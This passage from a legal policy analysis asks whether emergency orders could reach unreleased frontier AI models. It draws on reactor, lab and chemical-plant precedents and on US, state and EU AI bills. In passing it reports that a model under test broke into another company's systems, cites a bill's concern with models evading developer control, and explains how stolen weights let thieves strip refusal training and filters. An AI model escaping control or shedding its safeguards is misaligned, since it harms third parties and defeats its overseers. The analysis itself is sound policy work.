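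The order had two limits that would matter for AI. A suspended laboratory must stop using its select agents at once but can keep them in secure storage, and the order covered only agents on the list. The new coronavirus was not on it, so the laboratory worked on the virus in early 2020 while still partially suspended for failing to contain other germs. A law that listed dangerous kinds of model would leave a similar gap whenever a developer built a kind that the list's drafters had not foreseen.

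### Terrorists and chemical plants

The people who ran the Fort Detrick laboratory had made mistakes, but a statute on chemical plants let officials act even against a site that had followed every rule. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), the Department of Homeland Security oversaw security at sites with chemicals that terrorists might want to steal or blow up. The U.S. Code's *Civil enforcement* (2017) let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency order in response to an imminent threat of death, serious illness or severe injury, whether the threat came from a violation or from the risk of a terrorist attack that might affect the site. An approved security plan did not protect the company from such an order.

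The Secretary had to consult the company first if practicable, and could then order extra security measures without notice or a hearing. If stopping work was the best way to deal with the risk, the order could shut down some or all of the site. Under the ordinary procedure, the department sent a notice within 14 days of finding a violation, then issued an order giving the company up to 180 days to comply. It could usually stop operations only after that. The last section's T could therefore exceed six months, which is a long time to leave a chemical store exposed if the police have just learned of a plot against it.

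Congress put limits on this power that Denton's reactor orders did not have. Only the Secretary or one named under secretary could use it, and an order could go no further than the threat required. The company had 20 days to ask for a review. If the review was not complete 30 days after the request, the order lapsed unless the Secretary found in writing that the threat continued. Denton's orders had no end date, and the reactors stayed shut until the NRC was satisfied.

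The statute is useful here because a threat could be imminent without any fault at the site or any earlier harm. But an official still needed a reason to expect an attack, because the chemicals had presumably been on site for years and their danger was not new. The programme's authority ended on 27 July 2023 (U.S. Code, 2023), and the emergency power ended with it.

### When judges found no endangerment

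The waste statute, RCRA, covers storage as well as disposal, so a court could act over rusting drums before their contents reached a well. Judges have still wanted evidence that the waste threatens someone. Legal Planet's *No pre-contamination chicken litter injunction* (2009) describes a case in which Oklahoma asked for an injunction to stop large poultry companies' used chicken bedding from going onto fields as fertiliser while its lawsuit continued. The trial judge refused, and the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in a split decision.

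A federal judge in Colorado took a similar view of numerical limits. A county sued the successor of a company that had once owned its land, relying on the facts that contamination exceeded state standards and that regulators were still overseeing the clean-up. The judge held that these facts did not by themselves show an imminent and substantial endangerment (Siros 2011, *Contamination in Excess of State Standards Insufficient to Demonstrate RCRA Imminent and*). Regulators often set limits well below the level that makes people ill, so a site can exceed the limit without endangering anyone. A developer whose model had crossed a warning threshold in a test of dangerous skills could make the same argument.

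The most instructive of these cases is *Crandall v. Denver*, which the Tenth Circuit decided in 2010. Airlines at Denver's airport sprayed whole aircraft with de-icing fluid at the gates. The fluid can break down into hydrogen sulfide, a gas that can harm people at concentrations of around 5 parts per million, according to Courthouse News. After toxic levels turned up in a concourse basement, the airport restricted the practice, sealed the building better and moved the spraying to pads farther away. A current and a former airline employee still sued to have the practice prohibited, because the airport could start it again.

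The plaintiffs in *Crandall v. Denver, City & County of* lost at trial and on appeal. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (2010), they conceded that ending the practice they had challenged had at least partly removed the conditions behind the risk, but argued that the practice's possible return was itself an imminent and substantial endangerment. The appeals court held that they had not shown such an endangerment.

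This seems to conflict with the 1974 coal ruling, under which a mine could be an imminent danger even after the company had withdrawn its miners. Part of the difference is that the mine itself was still dangerous, whereas Denver had changed the practice that produced the gas. How quickly the danger could return also matters. A mining company could send its miners back on the next shift, but if an airport resumed spraying, the fluid would have to seep into the ground and break down before anyone breathed the gas, which would leave some time to go back to court.

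An AI developer that has paused a risky test is more like the mining company than the airport, because an engineer could reconnect the model to its tools in minutes. A judge should therefore give a voluntary pause less credit than the Tenth Circuit gave the airport, unless the developer has taken a step that is harder to reverse, such as deleting the test system's network connection and letting an outsider confirm the deletion.

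### What triggered the orders

In the reactor and laboratory cases, officials acted because they no longer had reason to believe that the barriers would hold. The contents were about as dangerous as before. A reactor core was as radioactive in February 1979 as it was in March, and the Army laboratory had been studying dangerous germs since 1969. At Fort Detrick, containment had failed. At the reactors, no pipe had broken, but the pipe calculations were worthless as evidence of safety.

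Congress wrote the same idea into drug law. Companies that handle controlled drugs must register, and the government can suspend a registration at once if there is an imminent danger. The U.S. Code defines that danger as a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious injury or drug abuse. The threat must result from the company's failure to keep effective controls against diversion (the leakage of drugs into illegal use) or to meet its other obligations. A warehouse full of opioids does not meet this definition if the controls are sound, however deadly the drugs would be if diverted.

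The poultry in the Chicago cold store is the main counterexample. The city seized it because of the food itself and did not claim that anything was wrong with the warehouse. But rotten chicken has no lawful use, so society loses nothing by destroying it if the inspectors are right. Reactors, by contrast, produce electricity, and the Army laboratory develops vaccines. When the contained thing is valuable, lawmakers have generally let people keep it on conditions and saved the emergency power for a breakdown of those conditions or, as in the chemical statute, for an outside attack.

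Dangerousness alone might still justify an emergency order. Under these laws, before a reactor starts up or a laboratory receives plague bacteria, the government has already decided that the hazard is acceptable if the operator follows certain rules. In an emergency, a broken rule is therefore often the only new fact. If an AI developer needs no one's permission to create a model, no official has made that earlier decision, and the regulator may learn at the same time what the model can do and how well the developer guards it.

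Licensing also shifts the burden of proof. Kenneke told the commissioners that the reactor owners had to show that their new calculations were valid. The owners had accepted that burden when they took their licences, along with a federal design standard for earthquakes that Denton could cite against them. An AI developer without comparable duties could answer that it had broken no rule, and the government would have to prove the danger. The reactor orders are therefore weaker support for action against an AI company than their facts suggest.

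Existing barriers can also become inadequate when the thing they contain becomes more dangerous. The pathogen programme requires three physical barriers only for its most dangerous agents, so a room with two may be lawful until a laboratory moves one of those agents into it. Similarly, a developer's security might be good enough for last year's model but too weak for one with far greater hacking skill. An official could then base an order on the gap between the model's capabilities and its safeguards, which fits the precedents better than an order that cited the capabilities alone.

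### How weights compare with germs and chemicals

As with these hazards, people can lock up model weights, limit who handles them and keep them in storage unused. The pathogen programme treats it as a serious lapse when records are too poor to show whether any material is missing. Even a perfect inventory of weights would not reveal a theft, because copying leaves the original in place. Inspectors would have to check who had access to the files and how much data had left the network. Pathogens are a closer match than chemicals, because a thief can take a drop from a vial and grow more.

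Stolen model weights also cannot be recalled. Thieves can share them without degrading them, and no later order against the developer would affect those copies. By contrast, a chemical weapon is used up in the attack, and quarantine or a vaccine can sometimes limit the spread of an escaped germ. An order against the developer is therefore useful only before the theft, when the only evidence may be a weakness in security. That supports acting on a failed barrier, as the pathogen regulators can, without waiting for signs that someone has exploited it.

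However, a thief still has to run stolen model weights, whereas an escaped germ can infect people without further human action, and a reactor accident can harm them without anyone intending it. The theft of weights is therefore more steps away from hurting anyone, and experts would dispute each of those steps, though they would not dispute the danger of plague.

A suspension like the one at Fort Detrick would not protect the weights from theft. The chemical statute is the better model for that risk because it let officials order stronger security while the plant kept running. Such an order would also cost less if the alarm turned out to be false. Maine Yankee's owner paid for ten weeks of replacement power, but a developer wrongly ordered to tighten access to its weights could keep training and testing.

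## Which AI laws and bills reach a model before release?

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, learns in testing that it is very good at breaking into computer networks, and decides not to release it. The weights stay on the company's servers, where outsiders can't use the model and staff aren't using it for now. An official may worry that a thief will copy the weights or that the company will change its mind and start using the model. Before arguing that either danger is imminent, the official needs a law that covers this unreleased model.

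### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a law that reaches AI models before release, but a House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes close. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it with four other members on 23 July 2026. Most of the bill concerns disclosure. Large developers would have to publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, pay outside auditors to check that they follow it, and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce.

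Section 8 goes further and would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding that any of these presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, and giving outsiders access mainly for development or testing does not count. The Secretary could therefore act against the development or internal use of a model that has not been deployed.

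The emergency power also covers more companies than the annual audit. The audit applies to developers that, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. An emergency order could bind any developer that has trained or begun training a frontier model, even if the developer has no revenue.

### Is the shelved model a frontier model?

Under the bill, a frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. The shelved model took three times that many. But a foundation model must also be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". Drafters often add such words because the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Here the words are part of the definition, so the bill would not apply to a model that was neither made available nor used in such commerce.

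The company has not made the shelved model available to anyone, so the question is whether it has used the model in commerce. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court interpreted a federal arson law that covers buildings "used in" interstate commerce or in an activity affecting it. After a man threw a petrol bomb into his cousin's home, prosecutors argued that the law covered the home because its mortgage, insurance and gas came from out of state. The Court unanimously rejected that argument and held that "used" meant active employment for commercial purposes. On that reading, the company would be using the model if staff had it write the company's software, but not if nobody opened the file.

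The government could reply that the company used the model when it trained and tested it. It could also argue that the definition cannot require customers or commercial work, because section 8 expressly allows the Secretary to suspend development, and a model in its first training run has neither. Judges try to avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. The company would answer that "development" still has some effect under its reading, since the Secretary could stop it from retraining a model that its customers already use. The government has the better argument about a model in training, because the bill also covers companies that have only "initiated the training" of a frontier model. The shelved model is a harder case, since the company has finished its work on it.

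The definition may not cover a model early in training. It applies to a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a run planned at 3 × 10²⁶ operations reaches that threshold a third of the way through. If the model attacked an outside system before then, the Secretary would have to argue that the planned total counts.

### The missing word

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that arises from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Under Section 8, however, the Secretary must find that development, deployment or internal use presents the risk, and she can suspend or restrict only those activities. The risk that a thief will copy a shelved model's weights comes from storage, so it can be a catastrophic risk under the bill without giving her grounds for an order.

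The company would point out that courts usually presume Congress acted deliberately when it used a word in one section and left it out of another. It could also argue that the bill's definition of AI spending lists "security" separately from "development", which would be unnecessary if developing a model included guarding it. The government could answer that the same definition calls the whole list "development expenditures".

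The omission may well be an accident. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, including storage, and the federal drafters appear to have borrowed them. The July text also shows signs of haste. Its definitions are numbered, but other provisions refer to them by letter, so "subsection (l)" apparently means paragraph 12. Still, a judge has to apply the words Congress enacts. Anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years, and judges are reluctant to stretch a law that carries criminal penalties.

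How much the gap matters depends on what the company does next. An order can depend on whether the developer has "specified safeguards or security measures" in place. If staff were using the model, the Secretary could forbid them to continue until the company had moved the weights to a more secure system. The company would probably improve its security to regain use of the model. The chemical-plant statute worked much the same way.

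That threat would not work on a company with no plans for the shelved model, because the company would lose nothing by being forbidden to use it. The file would stay as poorly guarded as before. The Secretary could not threaten to restrict the company's other models either, because she can restrict an activity with a model only if she finds that this activity with that model presents the risk.

Adding "storage" to the list in section 8 alone would not be enough. The section lets the Secretary suspend or restrict an activity, and suspending the storage of a file, read literally, means deleting it. A better amendment would let her order specific security measures and would reserve deletion for the worst cases.

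### How the government would find out

Outside section 8, the bill does cover storage. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, and the developer must follow that framework. If it didn't, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction and penalties of up to $1 million a day. This is the ordinary procedure for badly guarded weights, and a contested lawsuit could take months or longer.

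An official would first need to know that the shelved model existed. Large developers would have to register with the Department of Commerce, but the registration would list their owners, offices and contacts, not their models. They would also send the department a summary, usually every three months, of catastrophic risks from internal use, but a model nobody uses need not appear in it. Developers would have to report theft of the weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, which would be too late to prevent it.

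Very large developers, which are companies that over three years earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, would face closer supervision. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private inspector licensed by the government. The inspector could ask for access to records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. If it decided that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. This is the most likely way for her to learn about a shelved model before anything goes wrong, though the inspectors' duties, like section 8, refer to development, deployment and internal use.

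### A risk that is present or impending

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The definitions require the risk to be present or impending but set no date for the incident.

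This is the loose sense of imminence that judges have found in the waste statute, in which a present risk is enough. *Clapper*, the surveillance case, required the injury itself to be "certainly impending", whereas the FRONTIER Act applies "impending" to the risk, so the power extends even to a risk that has not yet begun. If the company planned to give its shelved model to its engineers on a Monday, the Secretary could argue the Friday before that the risk from internal use was impending.

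The words "foreseeable and material" would therefore have to be the main limit on the power, but the bill does not say how likely a disaster must be before the risk is material. Judges would disagree about whether a 1-in-500 chance of a model killing a hundred people is material, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the five reactors in 1979 on odds that may have been no higher.

The bill also covers a disaster only if the model causes it in one of three ways. The model must give help that the public cannot get elsewhere with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The bill could therefore apply if a thief used stolen weights to build a cyber weapon, but it would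 not apply if the thief used them to plan an ordinary bank robbery, however many people died.

In the waste cases, the loose reading was partly defensible because a judge had heard both sides before ordering anything. Section 8 lets the Secretary act before a judge hears the case, so its safeguards have to come from elsewhere in the text. One of those safeguards uses "imminence" in a different sense. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and to be heard, unless she determines in writing that "the imminence of the catastrophic risk forecloses" this. If imminence meant only that the risk was present, every order would qualify for the exception, because every order requires a present or impending risk. The exception makes sense only if the disaster, or the last chance to prevent it, is likely to come before the developer could respond.

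The bill therefore seems to contain two tests. The Secretary must meet the looser one to issue any order. To skip notice, she must meet something like the middle sense of "imminent", that the harm would occur before the procedure ends. For the shelved model, she might meet the first test with measurements of its hacking skill and evidence that staff would soon use it. To skip notice, she would need more, such as evidence that the company was going to connect the model to the internet that night.

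The middle sense would be hard to apply to the bill as a whole, because the bill has no ordinary procedure for stopping a model just because it is too dangerous. Inspectors recommend corrective action, and the developer must say within 14 days what it has done or plans to do. Commerce could write regulations making some corrections mandatory, and the Attorney General could sue over a broken duty. But if a developer followed every rule and its model were still too dangerous, section 8 would be the only way to stop it.

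### Forty-five days, then ninety

The emergency procedure has two stages. In the first, the Secretary issues a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, before writing up her full findings. The order binds the developer as soon as she serves it. It also covers versions of the model that the developer makes by altering the weights and, unless she decides otherwise, later models trained largely on the model's outputs. Without the rule on outputs, a developer could obey an order against a shelved model while using it to train a near copy.

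The developer has 10 days to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. She must show the developer the information she relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. She may choose a hearing officer to preside. The hearing comes after the order, and the same department issues the order and judges it.

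A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and it expires sooner if the Secretary decides the developer's application more than seven days before that limit. In that case, it lasts only seven days after her decision. If the developer applies on the first day, she must decide by day 31, so the order expires by day 38. If the developer waits until day 10 and she takes the full 30 days, she decides on day 40 and has five days left to issue a final order. If she misses her deadline, she cannot issue a final order while the application is pending, and the provisional order still expires on day 45. She cannot then issue another provisional order on the same facts.

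A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. A company could lose the use of its model for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a second finding. The company can ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and she has 14 days to answer.

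Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on a claim that section 8 or her authority under the Act was unconstitutional. It is unclear whether that exception would cover a claim that a particular order had denied a developer due process. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days and could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Filing the suit would not pause the order.

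These limits are more protective than the law behind the Michigan coal-plant case, where judges struck down an order more than a year after it had expired. They are less protective than the strip-mining statute, which sets a five-day limit for ruling on temporary relief. For a developer whose idle chips cost a great deal each day, the bill's harshest feature is the wait of up to 45 days before a judge can look at the evidence. Few companies would risk ignoring the order, because a breach would cost up to $10 million a day.

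### The bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act is not law, and its wording may change. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, and also to the Committee on Science, the day it was introduced. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), still showed it pending before Energy and Commerce in September.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a revised version, whose main change would let states keep stronger rules. The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. By 29 November nobody had released the revision's full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July wording is therefore the latest full version of section 8.

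Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Politico also reported that the new version would impose disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build further AI with people doing little of the work. Developers do this internally, so the change would give officials more information about internal use. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Trahan will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which may help her in the next Congress.

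### The AI Kill Switch Act

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would not reach the shelved model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence, order a company to slow down or shut off a powerful AI system.

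A bipartisan AI "kill switch" bill introduced in the House would require companies to keep the technical ability to halt a model, cut off its users and shut it down completely. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), regulators could choose measures ranging from reducing a model's capabilities to ordering a complete shutdown. Companies would also have to preserve records for investigators, including the model's weights. If the government later wanted a model deleted, the company could use those records as evidence to contest the order. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day.

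Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that are offered to third parties, cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. A model that has never been released has no customers and no revenue, so the bill would not cover it. Even a new model already on sale might not be covered for its first year.

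The bill also covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A company would have to report such an incident to the department within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that a model it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. Lieu could argue that an attack on another company's computers is no longer part of a test, but even then the bill would exclude the unreleased model because it is limited to systems offered to third parties.

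An incident is easier to prove than a risk, and requiring one before officials can act protects developers from speculative orders. This requirement would have satisfied the judges in the Michigan case, who wanted more than a "mere possibility" of harm. But it would stop officials from using emergency power to prevent the first disaster, which is the main advantage of that power. A similar rule would have blocked the 1979 reactor orders, because no earthquake had yet broken a pipe.

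The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, has said Congress could pass it before the current session ends.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and clearly covers the shelved model. Its definition of a foundation model doesn't require commercial use, and its threshold is the same 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal-use risk, normally every three months. The state can fine companies that break these rules, but SB 53 gives no official the power to order a company to stop using a model.

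Under the law, a developer ordinarily has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This test is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's definition, because the risk must come from an incident and must be of physical harm.

Under SB 53, unauthorised access to model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole the shelved model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the theft alone would not trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline, even though those 24 hours might be the best time to catch the thief. The FRONTIER Act drops this condition, so the theft alone would count as an incident. Like SB 53, it applies the 24-hour deadline to incidents that pose an imminent risk of death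 or serious injury.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further. Before starting training, developers of the largest models would have needed the ability to fully shut down both training and finished models. The Attorney General could have sued over a violation that caused harm or amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety, but could not have issued an emergency order. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were deployed in high-risk settings. His objection fits the common-sense view that danger begins with use, but it does not address the theft of an undeployed model.

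The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined deployment to include using the model as well as making it available to others. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the final law is weaker and resembles California's. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours but gives officials no power to stop a model.

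The July version of the FRONTIER Act would override much of this state law but leave room for a state emergency power. Its ban on new state obligations covers transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and does not mention emergency orders. California could therefore argue that it could still let its officials order stronger security for stored weights, a power the federal Secretary apparently would not have.

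### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is in force, unlike the federal bills, but it mostly regulates products. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A model reaches the market when its provider first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. By that definition, the shelved model is outside the Act.

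The EU AI Act is less clear about internal use. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, suggests that a company does not place a model on the market by using it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it internally for a process that is essential to a product or service in the EU. The Act would probably cover a developer whose unreleased model filtered every message that European customers sent to its chatbot. A developer whose unreleased model only helped its researchers design the next model could argue that it was not covered, at least until the customers' product depended on that work.

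Once a model is on the market, the provider's duties under the Act can also cover what it did before release. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, security or society, including those that come from the model's development. They must also protect the model from theft. A company that never releases its model has none of these duties under the Act.

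Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk across the EU. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission would not have to show that harm was imminent, but it would have to carry out an evaluation first. "Withdraw" and "recall" also make sense only for a model that has left the company. The Act does not apply to the shelved model, and more evidence of danger would not change that.

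### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The US government has already restricted powerful AI models without any of these bills. Lieu said Commerce had used its export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking capabilities. Commerce acted in June 2026, after Anthropic had released the models, so this is a precedent for limiting who may use a released model, not for stopping work on an undeployed one.

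Export controls could still apply before release, because they can cover technology that a company transfers to foreigners, including foreign employees in the United States. The Commerce Department might use them to keep some of the company's staff from accessing the shelved model's weights. They would be poorly suited to the other dangers, because thieves would ignore the licensing rules and American employees could keep using the model.

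The FRONTIER Act would narrow this route. Federal officials, including the President, could use only section 8 to limit how a developer develops, deploys or internally uses a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A Secretary who wanted to restrict a model for that reason would have to follow the bill's procedure, which includes deadlines and a hearing. She could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

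Like the emergency power, the exclusivity rule omits storage. It covers only limits imposed because of development, deployment or internal use. If another law let the government make the company guard its shelved weights, the FRONTIER Act would probably not take that authority away.

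## Does the risk of stolen weights make harm imminent?

A developer that shelves a model ends the risks that come from using it, but the model's weights remain worth stealing. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had an internal model, which it called Model 2, and no current plans to release it. An official who wanted to act against such a model because it might be stolen would have to explain how a theft could lead to injury, how soon, and whether an order could prevent it.

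### From theft to injury

Before stolen weights can hurt anyone, a thief has to get into the developer's systems, copy the files, find computers that can run the model, get past its safeguards, find a harmful use for it, and carry out that use.

Breaking into a developer's network can take months, and the developer may not notice. RAND, an American research organisation, wrote in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that most of the skilled groups that carry out long-running intrusions stay inside a network for years before they are discovered. The developer can reverse this step by shutting the intruder out, but only if it knows about the intrusion.

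Copying the weights takes time because the files are large. RAND put the weights of the biggest models at terabytes. Two terabytes would take about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, copying would take more than 18 days, which would give the developer time to notice. Once the thief has a complete copy, nobody can undo the theft.

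Running a model costs far less than training it. In 2024 RAND estimated that this cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or under $7 per million words. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the design the weights fit into, but RAND thought developers would find that harder to protect than the weights. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, hobbyists had a small version running on laptops within about a week. The largest models need many specialised chips, so a government could probably run a stolen one much sooner than a lone thief.

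Safeguards may not delay a thief. Some are filters that the developer runs alongside the model, and Anthropic acknowledges that people with stolen weights could use a model without them. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests, and anyone with the weights can undo that training. Justin Cappos, a computer security professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, called the safeguards on models whose weights are public "effectively meaningless". A thief might have even less trouble with an undeployed model, because its developer may not have finished training it to refuse.

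How long the last two steps take depends on the thief. A criminal gang could use a model with strong hacking skills to attack a hospital within days. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and could spend years failing. A rival company might only want to study the model, in which case nobody would get hurt. These timings are guesses, because the public knows of few stolen models and of no serious injury traced to one.

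The irreversible step, the theft, therefore comes early, and the slow, uncertain steps come after it. Pesticide exposure is similar, since the dose does its damage long before the illness appears. But a theft leaves more room to prevent the injury, because police can still catch the thief and hospitals can still repair their software. The developer, however, can no longer prevent the harm once the weights are stolen, so most orders a government could give it lose their purpose.

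### How well developers guard their weights

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each would probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and Level 2 stops most professional hackers who make a moderate effort. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 would stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, and Level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

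In 2024 RAND judged that Level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the Level 3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the second group is right, a developer's weights are secure only until a state makes stealing them a top priority.

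Companies rarely say which level they meet. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that this information was not public and that some weights were still on researchers' own machines. Anthropic has described its measures in more detail. In May 2025 it applied the ASL-3 standard, with more than 100 security controls, to its Claude Opus 4 model. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic said the controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state.

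The same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all insiders working for a state, and sophisticated insiders of any kind. On insiders, the standard seems weaker than RAND's Level 3.

When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic suggested that a company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone, and cited RAND's conclusion about Level 5. In its current roadmap, Anthropic aims to broadly strengthen its internal systems by 1 July 2027, and accepts that it may one day be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. Other researchers have begun to set out what Level 5 would require of an AI data centre, and published the first revision of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in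 2026.

The abilities that might attract thieves are also not always the ones that trigger stronger protection. According to the computer security blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic's policy has no formal rating for offensive hacking, even though hacking ability drove more of the changes in the company's August 2026 risk report, including those to the appendix on weight security, than anything else did.

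A developer can therefore follow its own policy and still be exposed to theft by a determined state. If a legislature allowed emergency orders only after a developer had broken its own rules, officials could not act on the threat from the most capable thieves. The chemical-plant statute avoided this problem by letting officials respond to an outside threat even when the plant's operator had done nothing wrong.

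### What thieves have taken so far

RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's LLaMA, and the second was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Neither model was undeployed when its weights leaked, because Meta had already given LLaMA to approved researchers and Mistral had given its model to an early customer.

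In April 2026, in a more recent incident, a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview without any known theft of its weights. The model has strong hacking skills, and Anthropic had opened it only to selected users. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group got in through a contractor's environment on the day Anthropic announced the model, and Anthropic found no evidence that they had affected its core systems. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. But the group had been using the model continuously and still had access when the story broke.

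Anthropic's August risk report appears to describe the same episode. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that the company contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and that nobody took model weights. No regulator could have issued an order faster than that. But Anthropic had taken much longer to discover the problem, and a regulator who relied on the company for information would have learned of it even later.

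Chinese developers have copied American models by another route, called distillation. They send a model large numbers of questions and train their own models on its answers. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found, in a joint report published in November, that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models by distillation or other means. Distillation requires a model's answers but not its weights, so keeping a model unreleased largely protects it from distillation, as long as no outsider can question it.

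None of these cases involved the theft of an unreleased model's weights from its developer's own systems. Few thefts of any model's weights are publicly known, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation. It describes letters in which Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights. He also asked for details of their defences. The companies did not immediately comment.

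The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never learns of most attacks by well-resourced states. Still, a judge could fairly ask why an official thought a theft was likely this month if she could not point to any past theft.

### The theft calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that experts put the chance that someone will copy a shelved model's weights at 10 per cent a year, spread evenly over time. The chance of a theft is then 1 − 0.9^(45/365), or about 1.3 per cent, within 45 days and 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, within two years. If the law required at least a one-in-ten chance, as in the example of the cracked wall, the government could use its emergency power only if its ordinary procedure took a year or more.

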